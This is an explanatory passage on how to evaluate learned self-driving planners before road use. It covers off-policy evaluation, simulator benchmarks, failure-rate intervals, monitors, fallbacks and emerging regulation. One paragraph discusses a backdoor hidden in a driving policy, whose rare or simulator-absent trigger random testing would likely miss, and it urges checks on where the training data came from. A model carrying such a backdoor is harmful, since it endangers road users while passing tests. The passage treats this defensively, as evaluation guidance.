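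Even with careful splits, a planner's closeness to the human path is a weak predictor of how well it drives. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared this measure with closed-loop results for seven planners on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator. Bench2Drive's driving score multiplies the share of the route completed by penalties for collisions and other infractions. UniAD stayed closest to the human path but had the second-lowest driving score.

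The paper reports a rank correlation of −0.36 between path error and driving score, where −1 would mean that a smaller error always went with a higher score. The correlation calculated from the figures in its table is about −0.14. Seven planners are too few to rule out a moderate link, but neither value justifies choosing a planner by its path error.

### Estimating the return from other people's driving

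Off-policy evaluation estimates how well a new policy would do from drives that someone else performed. The most direct method, importance weighting, gives more weight to recorded drives that the new policy would have been likely to produce:

estimated return = (1 ÷ n) × Σᵢ wᵢGᵢ

wᵢ = the product, over every step t of drive i, of π(aₜ, given sₜ) ÷ b(aₜ, given sₜ)

Here n is the number of drives and Gᵢ is the return of drive i. The new policy gives the recorded action probability π, and the recorded drivers took it with probability b.

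In a simple example with one decision, 25 per cent of drivers braked early, for a return of 10, and 75 per cent braked late, for a return of 4. The new policy would brake early half the time. Early braking therefore gets a weight of 0.50 ÷ 0.25 = 2, and late braking gets 0.50 ÷ 0.75 ≈ 0.67. The estimate is 0.25 × 2 × 10 + 0.75 × 0.67 × 4 ≈ 7, which is the correct average return for the new policy.

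Over a long drive, the weights multiply. Suppose the drivers chose between two actions equally often at every step, and the new policy chooses them 60 and 40 per cent of the time. Each step multiplies the weight by 1.2 or 0.8. The average weight stays at 1, but the average squared weight grows by a factor of (1.2² + 0.8²) ÷ 2 = 1.04 per step. If the steps are independent, the variance of the weight after T steps is

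1.04ᵀ − 1

At ten steps per second, the variance of the weights is about 33 after nine seconds and about 2,550 after 20 seconds. A log of 10,000 drives is equivalent to roughly 290 equally weighted drives at nine seconds and roughly four at 20 seconds. Most 20-second drives have a weight near 0.02, so a few with very large weights determine the result. If none of those few includes a crash, a dangerous policy can look safe.

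Several variants reduce this problem. One weights each reward only by the choices made up to that moment. Another divides by the sum of the weights instead of n, which usually lowers the variance but adds some bias. Fitted Q-evaluation trains a critic for the new policy and avoids the long product, but the critic can again be wrong about unfamiliar actions.

None of these variants can account for an outcome that is missing from the log. Suppose every recorded driver braked at a short gap, for a return of 10. The new policy brakes 90 per cent of the time and accelerates into a crash the other 10 per cent, for a return of −50. Its true average return is 4, but importance weighting estimates 9, and dividing by the sum of the weights raises the estimate to 10. The average weight of 0.9 instead of 1 is a sign that the log lacks some of the policy's behaviour, but dividing by the sum of the weights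 hides this by rescaling their average to 1.

Human drivers also don't record the probabilities of their choices, so the developer has to estimate b with another model. Steier recommends interval estimates when coverage is poor. Off-policy evaluation is most useful for short decisions and small departures from the recorded driving. It can help developers reject a policy before simulation, but a high estimate isn't enough to justify putting the policy on a road.

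### What simulator scores predict

Some benchmarks are a middle option between measuring path error and running a full simulation. NAVSIM uses recorded traffic to score one planned four-second path on collisions, road departures, time to collision, comfort and progress. Across eight planners, Wang, Jiang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.90 between NAVSIM and Bench2Drive scores, and NAVSIM predicted the Bench2Drive ranking far better than path error did.

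It still put three of the 28 pairs in the wrong order. SafeDrive had the best NAVSIM score for avoiding collisions and ranked third there overall, but it ranked fifth in Bench2Drive. Wang, Jiang and colleagues attribute the lower rank to penalties for slow driving. But they also say that the version of Bench2Drive used in this comparison reports slow driving separately from the driving score, so the cause remains unclear.

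Small differences in these driving scores mean little, because the same model's score varies by about five points between runs and most published scores come from a single run. Changing the rules for slow driving and time limits raised the score of one planner, Hydra-NeXt, from 65.89 to 73.86.

The eight planners also differ in their networks, sensors and training data. Wang, Jiang and colleagues cite a 2025 Waymo report in which prediction error and closed-loop failures had a regular relationship within one family of networks, but not across families. A score that takes little compute is therefore probably more useful for tracking versions of one design than for choosing between designs.

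*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of learned planners, recommends at least one test based on real logs and one reactive closed-loop test. It notes that steering controllers and simulator dynamics can also change closed-loop results. A high correlation between scores on two benchmarks doesn't establish that either predicts crashes on the road.

Evaluations should also report a measure of progress alongside collision rates. *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) adds a correction stage to existing planners and tests it in closed loop. On 36 routes, removing the part that encourages progress cut collisions from 10 to 2, but it also cut completed routes from 22 to 15. On the full set of 220 routes, the complete system raised the driving score by 13.63 points, with a 95 per cent interval of 10.10 to 17.20. The interval comes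 from comparing both systems on the same routes, which removes much of the variation due to route difficulty.

To check a reactive simulator, a developer can compare the simulated drivers' gaps, reaction times and braking with recordings not used to build the simulator. The developer should also test the policy against several models of other drivers, including some who do not yield.

### Shifted conditions and rare manoeuvres

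The next tests change one condition at a time, such as road friction, traffic density or sensor delay, by increasing amounts until the policy fails, to find the limits of its safe operating range. Combinations of these changes need separate tests, because a policy may handle a wet road or a late sensor reading alone but not both together.

Random sampling is a poor way to test rare manoeuvres. If turns across traffic make up 0.1 per cent of scenarios, a random set of 1,000 has a 37 per cent chance of containing none. The developer should run several hundred varied turns and report their results separately. The developer can then estimate an overall failure rate by multiplying each manoeuvre's failure rate by its share of normal driving and adding the results.

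A backdoor can be rarer still. If its trigger occurs once in 100,000 scenarios, the chance of meeting it in 1,000 random tests is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1 per cent

Raising the chance that the trigger appears at least once to 95 per cent takes about 300,000 tests. One appearance may not be enough to reveal the backdoor, since occasional triggers did little damage in some backdoor experiments. If the trigger is a mark that never appears in the simulator, no number of random tests will find it. It is therefore still necessary to check where the data came from after a good test result.

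### What 1,000 scenarios can establish

The conservative policy in the Waymo comparison collided in 4.1 per cent of 1,000 scenes. If the scenes are independent, an approximate 95 per cent interval is

0.041 ± 1.96 × √(0.041 × 0.959 ÷ 1,000)

or about 2.9 to 5.3 per cent.

A policy that has no collisions in 1,000 independent test scenarios could still have a true collision rate of about 0.3 per cent. At that rate, the chance of 1,000 scenarios without a collision is 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. In general, if n independent tests produce no failures, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3 ÷ n. Showing a rate below one in a million would therefore take about three million independent scenarios without a failure.

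Scenarios from the same drive are rarely independent. Suppose a developer takes 1,000 scenarios from 100 drives, ten from each, and the results within a drive have a correlation of 0.1. The 1,000 scenarios then carry about as much information as 1,000 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.1) = 526 independent ones, and the interval around 4.1 per cent widens to roughly 2.4 to 5.8 per cent.

None of these intervals accounts for simulator error. They also apply to the chosen scenarios, not to ordinary driving. A thousand nine-second scenes amount to only two and a half hours of driving, and a developer may have picked them because they are difficult. Converting the result into crashes per kilometre requires knowing how often each kind of scene occurs on the road.

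### Repeating the training

Two training runs on the same log can produce policies that drive differently. Suppose five runs produce policies with collision rates of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 12 per cent. The average is 5.2 per cent, but a 95 per cent confidence interval for the method's average extends from roughly 0 to 10 per cent. Testing each policy in ten times as many scenarios would hardly narrow this interval, because most of the variation comes from training.

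The vehicle will carry only one of these policies, so the developer must test that policy on fresh scenarios. The other runs show how reliable the method is. A 12 per cent result is a reason to investigate before retraining, even if the developer plans to release the 2 per cent policy.

### On the track

Closed-track tests run the policy on the real vehicle, with its actual brakes, tyres, sensors and computer. An extra delay of 0.2 seconds, which a simulator might leave out, adds 5 metres to the stopping distance at 25 metres per second. The developer can repeat simulated manoeuvres on the track, using soft targets in place of other vehicles, and compare stopping distances, steering and timing with those in the simulator. A large difference casts doubt on the simulator's other results as well.

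Track tests include too few runs to measure a low failure rate. Sixty runs without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate as high as about 5 per cent. Track tests also leave out the members of the public who make real traffic hard to predict, and the test drivers usually know what the car is supposed to do.

### Noticing unfamiliar situations

A policy that passes every test will still meet situations the tests did not cover. A monitor can compare the current situation with the training data, measure disagreement between several critics, or check whether sensor data conflict. When the monitor's measurement crosses a set limit, the vehicle switches to a fallback.

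The monitor's limit must balance false alarms against delay. If the monitor checks ten snapshots per second and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of them, it raises 36 false alarms an hour. Requiring five flagged snapshots in a row removes many of these but delays a real alarm by another 0.4 seconds, in which a car at 25 metres per second travels 10 metres. The developer should measure the false alarm rate and the delay on unseen recordings and in simulation.

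Some dangerous situations look familiar, such as the earlier example of merging in front of a driver who holds speed. Measures of physical danger can catch some of these. GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation, describes a European Commission paper that tested such measures on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a detection score (AUC) of 0.883, and time to collision scored 0.832. With these scores, either measure can still miss dangers and raise false alarms.

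The fallback needs to be defined as precisely as the policy's own task. Slowing down and leaving a larger gap may be enough for a brief sensor fault, while a more serious fault may require a stop at the roadside. Stopping immediately in a motorway lane can cause a crash. A separate, simpler controller should carry out the manoeuvre, because the policy network may be unreliable in the situation that triggered the fallback.

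If the person responsible for taking over the driving fails to respond, China's mandatory standard GB 44721:2026 requires the vehicle to aim to stop safely at the roadside, changing lanes if necessary, and to switch on its hazard lights, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The vehicle may stop in its lane if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe.

### Voluntary standards and law

ISO 21448, a 2022 standard from the International Organization for Standardization, covers harm from a system that works as built but isn't good enough for the situation, such as a policy that misjudges a merge. Under the standard, developers should look for the conditions that trigger such failures, test the system under the known conditions, and argue that the remaining risk from unknown ones is acceptable.

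ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies to artificial intelligence in road vehicles. It covers safety requirements, design, checks and maintenance for datasets themselves, so it is the closest match to the audits and repairs that offline training needs. Both documents are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them, and neither sets a single collision rate that every vehicle must meet.

In June 2026, the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules exist in two versions, under separate international agreements. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* explains that only the 1958 agreement lets a vehicle approved in one member country be sold in the others without further checks.

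The version under that agreement, UN Regulation 185, is not yet law. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives member countries six months to object, and the regulation is blocked if more than a fifth of them do. It therefore can't enter into force before the end of January 2027. The other version, a global technical regulation, takes effect only through national rules. In its *Notice and Request for Comment; Proposal for a New United Nations Global* (2026), NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, says each member is expected to start its own process for adopting all or part of it.

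Both versions centre on a safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough for the market. The January draft used a competent and careful human driver as the standard of comparison, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), manufacturers must also run a safety management system, test vehicles virtually, on a track and on real roads, and monitor them after release.

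According to session reports collected by GlobalAutoRegs, the rules rely more on these processes than on fixed tests with a pass mark. This suits learned policies, which could be tuned to pass a known test, but it leaves much to how the authority judges the evidence. GlobalAutoRegs also reports a June proposal that would require manufacturers to document the scope and limits of every simulation toolchain.

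Requirements specific to learned driving are less settled. In October 2026, Japan proposed studying whether systems that use one network for the whole driving task need their own provisions, because their decisions are hard to explain and reproduce. Another paper submitted to the UN process treats a retrained system as a new version that needs to be validated and assessed again. That would include a policy retrained on the same logs with only its reward corrected.

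*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) is already binding in the EU. It sets the approval procedure for fully automated vehicles, including criteria for trusting virtual tests and duties to report on vehicles in use. China's standard applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types from July 2028. In the United States, NHTSA is updating its guidance, which remains voluntary, and is accepting public comments until July 2027.

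### Evidence to demand before road use

A reviewer should ask the developer to set the limits for each test before running it. Otherwise, a developer who sees a 5 per cent collision rate can decide that 6 per cent was acceptable.

| Evidence | Reason to withhold approval |
|---|---|
| The origin and edit history of every dataset, with the original recordings | Nobody can explain a group of changed or added records |
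| Coverage and data errors for each dangerous manoeuvre | The log lacks a manoeuvre that the vehicle will need |
| Comparison with a well-tuned clone and the existing driving system | The new policy improves the average but causes more serious crashes |
| Results from unseen places and later periods | Performance falls sharply outside the training roads or dates |
| Reactive tests with several driver models, reporting both collisions and progress | Safety depends on other drivers yielding or on the car hardly moving |
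| Failure counts, intervals and the number of independent drives | The upper limit of an interval exceeds the agreed risk |
| Several training runs and a fresh test of the version to be released | One run fails badly and the developer can't explain why |
| Matching manoeuvres on the track and in the simulator | The real vehicle stops later or steers differently from the simulated one |
| Tests of the monitor and fallback, including false alarms and missed dangers | The fallback relies on the component that has failed |
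| A plan for reporting incidents, withdrawing the policy and testing updates | A retrained policy could reach vehicles without a new review |

An approval should specify the software version, roads, speeds and weather that the evidence covers. If the developer tested the policy only on dry motorways, good results don't justify approving it for a snowy city. The first vehicles to use the policy on public roads should also carry trained safety drivers.
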